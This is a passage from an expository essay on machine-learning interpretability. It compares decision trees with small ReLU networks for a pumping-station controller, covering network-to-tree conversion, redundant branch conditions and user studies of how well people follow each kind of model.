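Fifty leaves are still readable, but the number climbs quickly with more readings. One example is the rule that tests whether the last reading is above the average of the others. With two readings, the boundary is another diagonal, and the tree again needs 50 leaves for a 1 percent error. With three readings, the strips become a 17 × 17 grid of columns with 578 leaves. With four, the same construction takes 14 × 14 × 14 columns and 5,488 leaves, while the perceptron gains one weight for each added reading.

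A decision diagram doesn't help here because every strip has a different threshold, so there is nothing to merge. An extra input would help. If the tree could test x + y directly, it would need only one test. The tree for the 11-of-21 rule would also need only one if it could test the number of high sensors. The size of a tree therefore depends heavily on which quantities its designer lets it test. A count of high sensors is easy to understand, but Lipton's warning about heavily engineered inputs applies to sums of unlike quantities, such as a level and a flow.

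### Rewriting a network as a tree

If a tree may test weighted sums, it can reproduce any ReLU network exactly. For each ReLU unit, a yes/no test can establish whether its sum is positive (the unit is on) or not (it is off). The pump network from the beginning, with its units a and b, becomes:

1. Is 2 − L + 0.05 × D above zero? If no, switch off. If yes, go to test 2.
2. Is −0.5 − L + 0.05 × D above zero? If yes, run at 100 percent. If no, run at 80 − 40 × L + 2 × D percent.

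Two units have four combinations of on and off, but this tree has only three leaves because unit b cannot be on while unit a is off. The sum in b is always 2.5 less than the sum in a. One leaf holds a formula instead of a fixed speed, which lets the tree reproduce the network's gradual response.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, describes the conversion for networks with several layers. Once we know which units in the first layer are on, each sum in the second layer is a weighted sum of the original inputs, and we can calculate its weights by multiplying and adding. The tree tests these sums next. Repeating this for each layer produces a tree with one level for each hidden unit and a formula at each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward (loop-free) ReLU network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic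 Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the same idea to convert a controller trained as a network into a tree.

The tree built from a very small network can be informative. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. The units were leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative sums instead of setting them to zero. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many were unreachable. For example, once a test has found x below −1.16, a later test of whether x is below 0.32 can have only one outcome. Removing the unreachable leaves left five, each with a straight-line formula. Readers can see from these formulas that the network treats positive and negative values differently, although x² is the same for x and −x. They can also see that the network continues in a straight line beyond the outermost thresholds, so its error must grow there.

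### How large the converted tree can be

Each additional hidden unit can double the number of leaves. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) studies the quantity behind this growth, the number of linear regions in a network. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which a single linear formula gives the network's output. A network with N hidden ReLU units has at most 2^N linear regions, one for each pattern of units being on or off. For the pumping-station network, which has 32 hidden units, the limit is about 4.3 billion. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer alone would mean 2^64 branches, too many to write down.

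A network can have so many regions with so few weights because its layers reuse each other's computations. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to folding. The absolute value function folds the number line at zero, so 3 and −3 land on the same spot and all later layers process them identically. If you cut through folded paper and open it out, you find several holes, and each new fold multiplies their number. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes a network with one input whose L layers of four units produce a zigzag with 4^L straight pieces. With ten layers, this network has 152 weights and 1,048,576 pieces, and a tree that reproduces it needs a leaf for each piece.

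The pumping-station network could also be this complicated. A formula in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) implies that a network with eight inputs and two layers of 16 units has at least 4^10 (again 1,048,576) regions for some choice of weights. A tree with weighted-sum tests would need at least that many leaves to reproduce all of that network's output values.

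These are extreme cases, and the number of inputs limits what is possible. Montúfar and colleagues give the exact maximum number of regions for a single hidden layer. With 16 units, it is 39,203 for eight inputs but only 137 for two, since 16 lines can divide a sheet of paper into at most 137 parts. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) use this limit in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*. Their program creates a branch only if some input can reach it. If the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed, the size of the tree then grows as a power of the layer width instead of exponentially. They converted each of their test controllers for MountainCar and CartPole in less than a minute. The CartPole trees grew faster, which they attribute to CartPole having four inputs while MountainCar has two.

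Ordinary networks also seem to have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of units. Its theory and experiments suggest that training does not change this much. A converted tree may therefore be much smaller than 2^N, but still far too large to read.

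Some of the leaves may also be unnecessary. Chang and colleagues work through an example of a tiny controller with one hidden unit and three possible actions. Its tree has three leaves, but two of them give the same action, so a single test on one input would be enough. The conversion creates a leaf wherever the network's internal formula changes, even if its decision stays the same.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the tree manageable by building only the branches that training examples reach. They estimate that their program would convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, while an earlier exact method would take around 10^50 years. However, the tree has no branch for a pattern of units that never occurred in the training data, although the program can add one later. For a pumping station, the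 missing branches could well be those for burst mains and power failures.

Monke and colleagues also say that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand directly, because each test involves several inputs, so they instead use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. If each test could use only one input, the tree would have to approximate every slanted boundary between regions with a series of steps. The conversion shows that the same model can be written as a network or as a tree, but it does not make a network as readable as the trees that gave decision trees their reputation for transparency.

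### Rules that suit trees

A small network can match a huge tree only when the leaves follow a pattern. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a network's number of parameters limits the variety of functions it can compute, however many regions it has. The pumping-station network has 484 parameters, and changing one weight alters many regions at once, so even if the network has a million regions, nobody can choose a separate formula for each.

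Suppose instead that engineers have set a pump's speed separately for each of 100 bands of demand. For example, one speed avoids a flow that makes a pipe vibrate, and another limits noise near a school. The speeds follow no overall pattern. A tree needs 99 thresholds and 100 speeds, or 199 numbers, and reaches the right speed in at most seven tests. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add one bend to the output. A jump between speeds needs two bends, one where a steep ramp starts and one where it ends. The 99 jumps therefore need 198 units and 595 numbers, and the speed is still slightly wrong on the ramps. More layers might reduce the number of parameters, but no network with fewer than 199 could match every possible choice of bands and speeds.

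The general method for turning a tree into a network also produces a network that grows with the tree. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) describes a three-layer design whose first layer has one unit for every test in the tree, so a complete tree of depth h needs 2^h − 1 units in that layer. A balanced tree with a million leaves would need 999,999. *Multiple Instance Learning with Trainable Decision Tree Ensembles* (2023) uses a similar design.

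A tree suits exceptions that apply in separate circumstances, but independent exceptions that can occur together are among its worst cases. The demand bands never overlap, so each branch has to deal with only one of them. Suppose instead that the station has ten safety interlocks, each with three sensors of its own, and must trip if all three sensors of any interlock read high. Before a tree can let the pumps run, it must find a low sensor in every interlock. There are 3^10 = 59,049 ways to pick one sensor from each interlock, and by the same argument as for the 21 sensors, each needs its own leaf. A network needs only ten hidden units, one for each interlock, and a decision diagram needs 30 test nodes. Dahiya and Mahajan study this kind of rule under the name Tribes.

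### Box-shaped regions and shallow networks

Trees most naturally describe box-shaped regions, such as "level between 2 and 4 m and demand between 10 and 30 litres per second", which needs four tests. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) asks how well ReLU networks with one hidden layer can represent such regions.

The size of the network needed depends on what it has to output. A small one is enough if it only has to produce a score that is above a threshold inside the box and below it outside. Four ReLU units can each measure how far the state lies beyond one of the box's four limits, and their total is zero inside the box and positive everywhere else. Kumar proves a similar result for a smooth score that equals 1 throughout the box and is less than 1 outside it.

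A score that is close to 1 inside the box and close to 0 outside is much harder to produce. Kumar measures the complexity of a score by its Radon total variation, which is roughly the smallest total weight that a one-hidden-layer network needs to produce it, even with unlimited units. For a box with sharp edges, this is infinite. With one input, this is because a ramp from 0 to 1 gets steeper as it gets narrower, so a perfectly sharp edge would need infinite weights. With two or more inputs, the measure generally stays infinite even if ramps replace the sharp edges. Blurring the whole box makes it finite, but Kumar's bound on it then grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A shallow network can get arbitrarily close to the sharp box only if its weights grow without limit, and the alternative is to add layers.

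Kumar also trained networks on a five-dimensional box, using 100,000 examples. As the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 256, the fit improved, and half the sum of the squared weights, a stand-in for the complexity measure, rose from 24.1 to 374.8. A wider network has more weights to add up, so these figures alone do not show that a good fit requires high complexity. The proofs are stronger evidence, although they cover only networks with a single hidden layer.

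The easy version of the task is enough for a controller that only decides whether to trip, and a network may handle a few boxes as compactly as a tree. The harder version matters if operators also see the score. Two networks can trip in the same states but give very different scores just outside the box, so a score of 0.9 might mean that the station is about to trip or that it is far from tripping.

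## What does reading one branch tell an operator, and what does it leave out?

An operator who reads one branch of a tree gets a complete rule for some of the plant's states. In the pump tree, one branch is the rule "if the level is below 2 m and demand is above 30 litres per second, run at 100 percent". Every state follows exactly one branch, so no other branch can override this rule. The rule also covers states that never occurred in the training data, and the operator can check it against the gauges without looking at the other three leaves.

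In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) built a decision tree to control a building's heating and cooling. Its six inputs are the indoor temperature, the number of people present, and the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed and solar radiation. Each test compares one of these with a threshold, and each leaf holds a thermostat setting, so a building manager can read any branch in familiar units.

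The tree always gives the same setting for the same state, unlike the controller it replaced, which searched for good settings partly at random. When An and colleagues ran the old controller ten times through the same simulated day, its settings varied widely. At one moment, its chances of choosing 15 °C and 22 °C were each above 10 percent.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that a tree is decomposable only if its inputs mean something. Preparing the data for training can obscure that meaning. Engineers often rescale readings so that each input has an average of 0 and a similar spread. If the level averages 3 m with a standard deviation of 1.25 m, the test "is the level below 2 m?" becomes "is input 1 below −0.8?". An engineer who knows the average and standard deviation can convert the threshold back to metres, but a score that blends a dozen sensors can't be converted to a reading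 on a gauge.

### Editing a leaf and editing a weight

Suppose the engineers decide that 60 percent is too slow for a low tank with modest demand, and change that leaf to 70. The controller now acts differently only when the level is below 2 m and demand is at most 30 litres per second. If they also raise the first threshold from 2 m to 2.5 m, that change can affect the controller's action only when the level is between those two values.

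An and colleagues use this property to make repairs. They require the setting to be below the indoor temperature when the building is too warm, and above it when the building is too cold. Their software finds and corrects the leaves that break these rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes similar edits to trees that play Atari games, made to correct players that had learned to pursue the wrong goal.

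The guarantee covers the action in each state, but not what the plant does over time. At 70 percent the tank fills faster, so the controller will spend less time in the edited leaf and more in others. If a tree contains repeated subtrees, the same fault may occur in many leaves, and each will need the edit.

Changing a weight in a network usually has wider effects. Suppose the engineers want the pump network to respond 10 percent more strongly to a shortfall, so they raise the weight on unit a from 40 to 44. This changes the speed in every state in which the pump runs. With 3 m in the tank and a demand of 30 litres per second, the speed rises from 20 to 22 percent, as intended. But with 1 m and 40 litres per second, it rises from 100 to 112 percent, because unit b's weight of 40 held the speed at 100 only while unit a's weight was also 40.

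Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, describe the same problem in larger networks. Retraining a network or adjusting its weights to fix one fault can spoil correct answers for very different inputs, and can even undo an earlier repair. They therefore leave the existing weights alone and add a second, small network as a patch. Their method works as follows:

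1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input.
2. Calculate the smallest correction to the region's formula that removes the fault everywhere in it.
3. Build a "support network" that outputs 1 inside the region and drops quickly to 0 outside it.
4. Use the support network to switch the correction on inside the region and off elsewhere.

Outputs in a narrow strip around the region change slightly, because a ReLU network's output is continuous. Outputs farther away stay exactly the same.

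Engineers can therefore make local edits to a network, but they have to construct the boundary that a tree's leaf already has. By Fu and Li's formulas, patching a four-sided region in a network with one output takes eleven extra ReLU units, more than the entire pump network has. The region's sides are generally slanted, so an operator can't describe it by giving a range for each gauge.

### Why people find small trees easy to grasp

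Decomposability explains why a person can read part of a tree, but not why people feel that they understand the whole tree. On this second question, the philosopher Räz (2024) asks in *ML interpretability* what it takes to grasp a model's behaviour over all its inputs. Signs of grasping it include being able to work out how the answer changes when an input changes, and to foresee the general pattern without calculating.

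In Räz's account, a tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one answer for each, and people understand the division through the tree. An arbitrary division into rectangles could be very hard to describe, but a tree repeatedly splits regions in two, so a short list of conditions is enough to describe any region.

A person can learn about a whole linear model by experimenting at a single point. If one more litre per second of demand raises the pump speed by 2 points in one state, it does so in every state. This doesn't work for a tree, because its behaviour in one region reveals nothing about its behaviour in another. Räz says that people grasp linear models from the bottom up and trees from the top down, so someone who reads only one branch misses the top-down view.

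Räz also limits the claim to small trees. A tree of unlimited size can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so it can imitate arbitrarily complicated functions, and nobody would call those interpretable. He treats interpretability as a matter of degree and gives no size at which a tree stops being interpretable. The number of inputs matters less than the number of splits, because a reader can ignore any input the tree never tests.

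Räz ranks deep neural networks low on interpretability because they have many inputs and parameters, strong non-linearities and complicated interactions between inputs. A network with eight inputs and 484 parameters has fewer of both, but how non-linear it is and how complicated its interactions are depend on how its units combine the inputs.

One of Räz's examples of an interpretable model, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), is built from ReLUs. In the simplest version, each ReLU uses a single input, so an engineer can plot separately what the tank level and demand each contribute to the pump speed. This version is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer in which each unit takes only one input, and it is decomposable in much the same way as a tree. Ordinary training doesn't impose this restriction, and most hidden units combine all their inputs.

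### Tests that made no difference

A branch lists every test on the way to its leaf, but some of those tests may not have affected the answer. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the model's answer whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if dropping any one value would allow the answer to change. The conditions on a branch always form a sufficient reason, but often not a minimal one.

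Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, illustrate this with a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post:

1. Is the post long? If yes, skip. If no, go to test 2.
2. Does it start a new thread? If yes, read. If no, go to test 3.
3. Is the author known? If yes, read. If no, skip.

For a short follow-up post by a known author, the tree uses all three tests and outputs "read". But a short post by a known author leads to "read" whether it starts a thread or is a follow-up, so "short" and "known author" are together a sufficient reason for the output. This reason is minimal because a long post leads to "skip", and so does a short follow-up by an unknown author.

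An unnecessary condition on a branch is true, but it can mislead an investigator. Izza and colleagues worry about a physician who looks at irrelevant conditions and misses the symptoms that matter. An engineer who asks why a pump stopped, and finds twelve conditions on the branch, could spend hours investigating a valve position that made no difference.

An input on a branch can be irrelevant only if another leaf has the same answer. The pump tree has four leaves with four different speeds, so both inputs on each two-input branch are necessary. A million-leaf tree that chooses among four pump settings averages 250,000 leaves per setting, which leaves far more room for irrelevant inputs.

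### Redundancy in the smallest possible trees

Better training can't always remove the irrelevant tests. Izza and colleagues prove this with a rule that gives a positive answer if any input is positive. The station with 21 pressure sensors would follow this rule if it tripped whenever any sensor read high.

Suppose the rule is to trip if any of 21 sensors reads high. Whichever sensor the tree tests first, a high reading causes a trip and a low one leaves the same problem with 20 sensors. The tree must therefore be a chain, and its longest tripping branch has 20 low readings followed by a high one. That branch has 21 conditions, but the high reading is a sufficient reason by itself. Changing the order only changes which sensor comes last. With m sensors, the longest tripping branch has m conditions where one would be enough, so the redundancy grows without limit as m increases, even in the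 smallest tree for the rule.

A tree's branches can't overlap, even when the reasons for a decision do. "Sensor 3 is high" and "sensor 8 is high" are each a good reason to trip, and both may be true at once. A tree has to assign that state to a single branch, so it adds conditions to keep the branches apart. Izza and colleagues show that a tree avoids redundancy only if non-overlapping minimal reasons can describe its whole rule, which they think will rarely happen in practice.

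### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in decision trees that two training programs produced from 67 public datasets. One program, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. On average, 32.1 percent of its branches contained at least one redundant input, and those branches covered 20.1 percent of all possible combinations of input values. For the other program, Incremental Tree Induction, the averages were 46.9 percent and 37.7 percent.

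One study found branches with unnecessary tests in all 24 of the example trees it took from textbooks and papers. Programs that search for the best possible small tree also produced such branches. In one of their trees, for tic-tac-toe, a branch tests five squares although two of them are enough to determine the answer.

The excess can be much greater on long branches. Izza and colleagues give these examples from deep trees:

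| Dataset | Depth of tree | Length of branch | Inputs in a minimal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| coil2000 | 12 | 10 | 2 to 4 |
| kddcup | 29 | 27 | 12 or 13 |
| ann-thyroid | 48 | 40 | 5 or 6 |
| fars | 60 | 48 | 9 |

The comparison slightly overstates the reduction, because a long branch may test the same input several times and the reason includes it only once. But an engineer would still much rather have ranges for 9 inputs than a list of 48 tests. The fars tree has almost 10,000 nodes, so it is the closest of these examples to a very large controller.

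None of these trees controls a plant, so the percentages may not apply to trees that do. But redundancy seems likely to increase with tree size. Izza and colleagues report that allowing deeper trees usually raised the share of redundant branches. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) also found many redundant conditions in every type of tree model it tested. In one type, redundancy rose strongly with the number of rules.

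Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees are not interpretable if interpretable means having short explanations. That is a fair conclusion from their definition, but even a branch with 40 unnecessary conditions correctly states what the controller will do when all its conditions hold.

### How software removes the excess

Izza and colleagues also supply a remedy, an algorithm that reduces any branch to a minimal sufficient reason. It starts with the inputs that the branch tests, each restricted to the range that the branch allows. All other inputs are free, meaning that they can take any value. The algorithm then does the following for each input on the branch:

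1. Free that input provisionally.
2. Walk down the whole tree from the root. At a test on a free input, follow both sides. At a test on a restricted input, follow only the sides that its range allows.
3. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different answer, the input matters, so restore its restriction. If every leaf it reaches has the same answer, leave the input free for good.

For the short follow-up by a known author, the algorithm might free the length first. The walk can then reach the leaf for long posts, where the answer is "skip", so the length restriction has to stay. Next, the algorithm frees the thread. A new thread leads to "read", and so does a follow-up by a known author, so the thread is irrelevant and stays free. Finally, the algorithm frees the author. A follow-up by an unknown author leads to "skip", so the algorithm restores the author restriction. The remaining restrictions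 are "short" and "known author".

The work of removing the redundancy grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of inputs. A million-leaf tree with eight inputs needs up to 16 million node visits, which a computer can do easily. In the experiments, the removal took between 0.025 and 5.4 seconds per tree.

An operator with a printout of one branch can see which tests the controller made and what it did, but can't tell which of those tests mattered, because that depends on what the other leaves contain. To explain the decision concisely, someone, or at least software, has to search the whole tree.

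The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm frees the inputs. One branch of the coil2000 tree has 39 minimal reasons, and the algorithm finds one of them, which may not be the shortest. *ExplAIner* (2026) notes that finding the shortest reason is NP-hard for trees.

A branch can omit a reason for the decision. For a long follow-up by an unknown author, the branch contains only the condition "long" and ends at "skip". But the tree would also skip a short follow-up by an unknown author, so shortening the post would not change the result. Similarly, a plant operator who reads that a pump is off because the tank is full might expect it to restart when the level falls, but if an alarm is also active, a different branch may keep it off.

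### The order of the tests

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of tests in a tree can be arbitrary, although people naturally take the first test to be the most important. Suppose a pump may start only if a valve is open and the tank has room. One tree tests the valve first and another the tank, but both give the same answer in every state. A standard measure of importance still ranks the two inputs differently in the two trees.

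Different trees often represent the same rule. McTavish and colleagues collected all the small trees that scored close to the best on several datasets. For data on criminal reoffending, they found an average of 12,785 trees, which represented only 2,135 different rules. Training programs generally return one of the equivalent trees arbitrarily.

The order of the tests matters when a sensor fails. If the valve sensor is dead and the tank is full, an operator can't get past the first test in the tree that starts with the valve. With the tree that starts with the tank, the operator learns from the first test not to start, which is the right answer.

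McTavish and colleagues solve this by rewriting the tree as a list of conditions for each answer, without any order. The tree for posts becomes:

- Read if the post is short and starts a thread, or if it is short and the author is known.
- Skip if the post is long, or if it is a follow-up and the author is unknown.

No condition in the list is redundant, and a reader can apply any line whose values are known. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) prove in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that the method for shortening the list can take exponential time on some trees. They give faster algorithms that compare trees, explain answers and handle missing values without building the shortest list.

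### What happens across the thresholds

A branch shows when its rule stops applying, but not which rule applies instead. In the pump tree, finding that rule takes at most one more test. In a balanced tree with a million leaves, the other side of the first test leads to half a million leaves.

Izza and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of inputs whose change could alter the answer. For the short follow-up by a known author, length is one such set and author is another. Software finds these sets by comparing the current branch with every branch that gives a different answer and noting which inputs conflict. In a million-leaf tree where each of the four pump settings appears on a quarter of the leaves, this takes 750,000 comparisons. A sufficient reason must include at least one input from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the answer could change while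 every input in the reason stayed the same.

The arithmetic behind a single network decision can tell an operator more than a branch does about the effect of small changes. With 3 m of water in the tank and a demand of 30 litres per second, only unit a of the pump network is on, and the pump speed is 20 percent. The weights show that another 0.1 m of water would lower the speed by 4 percentage points, and another litre per second of demand would raise it by 2. At this demand, the same formula holds for all water levels from 1 m to 3.5 m, a range the reader can calculate from the points at which units switch on or off.

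The network's advantage is smaller if it chooses among fixed settings, because its action can then change abruptly too. The operator can still see how close the second-highest output was to the highest. A leaf doesn't show how close the decision was, although the operator can compare the current readings with the thresholds on its branch.

Reading one branch also doesn't show whether the controller treats similar states alike. Ordinary tree training doesn't force neighbouring leaves to have similar answers. An and colleagues trained their tree on the old controller's most frequent choice in each sampled state. Since that controller sometimes spread its choices almost evenly, it could narrowly favour 21 °C in one state and 16 °C in a nearby one, and those two choices could become neighbouring leaves. Each branch would look reasonable on its own, so an operator would have to compare them to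 notice the jump.

### Where the thresholds come from

The 30 in "demand above 30 litres per second" may be just the demand in one of the training examples, though an operator may assume it has some engineering significance, such as the capacity of a pipe. Räz describes how CART (classification and regression trees), a standard training method, picks its thresholds. It tries splitting the training data at every recorded value of every input, keeps the split that leaves the smallest error, then repeats the process in both parts. Räz also notes that small changes in the training data can change the resulting tree.

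The origin of a threshold is even harder to trace in the heating system. An and colleagues first used the building's historical records to train a model of how its temperature responds. The old controller used this model to search for good settings, and CART then fitted the tree to the results. A threshold of 7 °C outdoors could reflect the building itself, an error in the temperature model, chance in the search or the choice of samples, and an operator can't tell which from the branch alone.

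The choice of samples matters most in unusual conditions. Finding the old controller's choice for one state took about half a second, and An and colleagues estimated that covering even a coarse grid of states would take 444 hours. They instead sampled states from the building's records and added a little random variation, so the training data had many examples of ordinary weather and few of extreme weather. A branch for a heatwave therefore rests on few examples, but it looks as definite to an operator as a branch for mild weather.

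Neither a tree's branches nor a network's weights show where they came from. The tree has one practical advantage because each training example ends up in a single leaf. Engineers can print the number of examples beside each leaf, so an operator can see whether a rule rests on thousands of recorded decisions or on three.

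## How well do people follow trees and small networks in experiments?

Counting tests and weights shows how many steps a reader has to take, but not how often people get them right. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues measured this directly, using decision trees and some very small networks.

### Trees against networks of a few units

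Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person worked with a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression, in random order. A logistic regression is in effect the smallest possible network, a single unit that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had genuinely tried.

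The models gave yes or no answers about invented data with two, three or five inputs. The inputs had letters instead of names, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject. The trees had no depth limit, and an example in the paper has one leaf after 5 tests and another after 10. The networks had three ReLU units in each hidden layer. A footnote mentions only one hidden layer, but a worksheet in the paper shows two. The network on that worksheet has two inputs and 25 parameters (18 weights and 7 biases), about a twentieth of the pumping-station network's 484.

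Participants saw each tree as an ordinary diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. The network's worksheet had one page per layer.

Each participant first worked out the model's answer for a given input. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. For this second question, participants could look at their completed worksheet but had no blanks to redo the calculation. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and half of the changes altered the answer, so someone who guessed would be right half the time on either question.

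| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did much better with the trees than with the networks on both questions. Their 499 correct answers about changes to the network were not significantly better than guessing after a strict correction for the 28 statistical tests that the researchers considered. Without the correction, guessing would produce a result this far from chance about 3 percent of the time, so a few participants may have partly understood the networks.

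The percentages overstate how many people followed each of the three models, because people who couldn't follow a model could still guess correctly. If everyone who failed to follow a model guessed, about 54 percent of participants followed the tree on the first question and 20 percent followed the network. For the second question, the figures would be 55 percent and 7 percent.

Working through a network also took much longer, in some cases more than 30 minutes. A network like the one on the worksheet has only 27 weights, even with five inputs. At that pace, the 448 multiplications in the pumping-station network would take more than eight hours. The earlier estimate of two and a half hours was for someone comfortable with a calculator.

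People followed the tree more reliably than the weighted sum, even though the data should have suited the networks. All three models classified the test examples perfectly, so a single weighted sum was enough to separate the two classes. The researchers had also rotated the data in three of the four datasets, which presumably slanted the boundary between the classes and forced the tree to follow it with a staircase of tests.

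Part of the difference may come from the worksheets. In the last step, participants had to use a search engine to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. They could have just checked whether the total was above zero, which always gives the same answer. Better worksheets would probably have raised the scores for the logistic regression and the network, though it is hard to say by how much.

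### Why the network's arithmetic did not help

The results for small changes are surprising because, as with the pump network, a reader can learn more about such changes from the arithmetic behind a decision than from a branch of a tree.

One question printed in the paper changes an input from −85 to −89, and participants would have needed to notice that this doesn't affect the output. In the original calculation, all three units in the second hidden layer output zero. The change pushes two of them further below zero, and the third has zero weights on all its inputs, so it can't change. The answer therefore stays "no". Someone who understands ReLUs can see this in under a minute without recalculating anything.

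Participants had no training in how neural networks work, and the researchers designed the worksheet for people who knew only arithmetic. Such a person can complete every step without realising that a unit at zero stays at zero when its sum falls further. The information was on the page, but participants needed a general understanding of networks to use it. A tree diagram requires much less understanding, since participants only had to follow it again with the new value to answer the second question.

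Slack and colleagues noticed that people spent much less time on the second question than on the first for all three models. They took this as a sign that participants reasoned from their first answer instead of starting again. That is plausible for the trees, but many participants may have given up and guessed on the networks, where answers were close to chance.

The experiment used members of the public, and a control engineer would probably do better with the networks. Still, it shows that being able to step through a calculation, which is Lipton's working version of simulatability, does little to help a person predict the result for a slightly different state.

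### An extrapolation to very large trees

Slack and colleagues tested only local inspection, and none of their trees had close to a million leaves. They acknowledge Lipton's point that a small network may be more interpretable than a very large tree. To allow such comparisons, they chose a measure of effort that applies to every type of model: the number of operations a computer performs to reach an answer.

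In one count, each test in a tree takes three operations: looking up the input, checking whether the current node is a leaf, and making the comparison. Reaching the leaf adds two more. A branch of 5 tests takes 17 operations, and a branch of 10 takes 32.

People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy fell with trees but showed no clear trend with logistic regressions or neural networks, perhaps because each of these two models covered only a narrow range of operation counts. Their ranges also did not overlap, which made it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of model type.

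Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model with more than 100 operations. But they showed participants no other kind of model with a similar number of operations, because it might have been too large to display. So they could not tell whether people failed because of the number of operations or because the model was a network.

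If the number of operations was the cause, people could follow single decisions in trees thousands of times larger than the balanced tree with a million leaves, but not in the pumping-station network. A decision in the million-leaf tree takes only 62 operations. A branch of 32 tests takes 98, just under the limit, and a balanced tree of that depth has 2^32 leaves, or about 4.3 billion. The network needs at least 896 operations for a decision, counting only multiplications and additions.

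Slack and colleagues do not make this extrapolation. The figure of 100 operations comes from networks, while accuracy with trees was already falling at much lower counts. Errors also add up along a branch. A reader who misreads one test in a hundred has an 82 percent chance of getting through 20 tests without a mistake, and a 72 percent chance of getting through 32. At the same error rate, someone doing 448 multiplications has about a 1 percent chance of making no mistake. However, a small arithmetic mistake often leaves the chosen action unchanged, while a wrong turn near the root of a tree leads to an unrelated part of it.

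An operation count also leaves out the work of finding the next test. That was easy in a diagram that fit on a screen, but the million-leaf tree is too large to draw that way. The extrapolation makes sense only if software shows the reader one test at a time, and it applies only to balanced trees and to following one decision.

### Size and shape within one type of model

Other experiments have kept the type of model the same and changed its size. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues did this using 11 decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves each. The trees sorted animals into seven groups such as mammals, birds and fish, a subject everyone in the study knew. The 69 respondents were researchers, staff and students in computing, and 52 answered all 98 questions.

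The questions included four kinds of task, which took an average of 16 to 27 seconds:

- classify an animal by following the tree (97.6 percent correct)
- check whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals (96.0 percent)
- say which features would have to change, or stay the same, to put an animal in another group (87.7 percent)
- discover an unusual property within a group, such as a bird that can't fly (72.8 percent)

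Respondents who used trees to classify animals were far more accurate than Slack and colleagues' participants were at following theirs, even though they chose among seven answers instead of two. They knew more about computing, their trees were smaller, and the inputs had familiar names like "feathers" and "backbone". They rated a tree with meaningful names as clearly more comprehensible than the same tree with meaningless ones, which supports Lipton's warning about anonymous features.

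Piltaver and colleagues were the first to measure the effect of question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer a question. It mattered more than any other property they tested. In the classification task, greater question depth significantly increased response times in 13 of 18 comparisons and difficulty ratings in 16. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and hardly any when the answer was close to the root.

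When respondents rated whole trees, however, their ratings followed the number of leaves more closely than the depth, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.57. More than 90 percent found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. People therefore responded to the length of a branch when they had to follow it, and to total size when they had to judge the whole tree. Lipton had proposed these two subtypes of simulatability without an experiment.

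The discovery task is the closest of the four to finding a fault, because the person has to search the tree for something odd without knowing where it is. Respondents answered wrongly more than a quarter of the time, on trees with at most 11 leaves. Data-mining experts got 89 percent right and students only 64 percent, although the two groups were equally good at checking statements. Evidently, being able to follow a tree's branches does not guarantee being able to search it, and training makes a large difference to how well people search.

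Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees. On average, respondents did not rate even the hardest of the 11 trees as difficult to comprehend. Difficulty also can't keep rising with the number of leaves indefinitely, since a person who can't comprehend a tree with 10,000 leaves will hardly notice if it grows to a million. The effect of branch length seems more likely to persist, because people still have to read each additional test.

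*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the size of rule sets. A rule set is a list of independent if-then rules with no root to start from, so a reader has to scan the list for the rules that apply. Participants used the rules to choose a medicine for an imaginary alien based on its symptoms or, in a parallel version, to choose a meal. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants could not rely on what they already knew about medicine or food.

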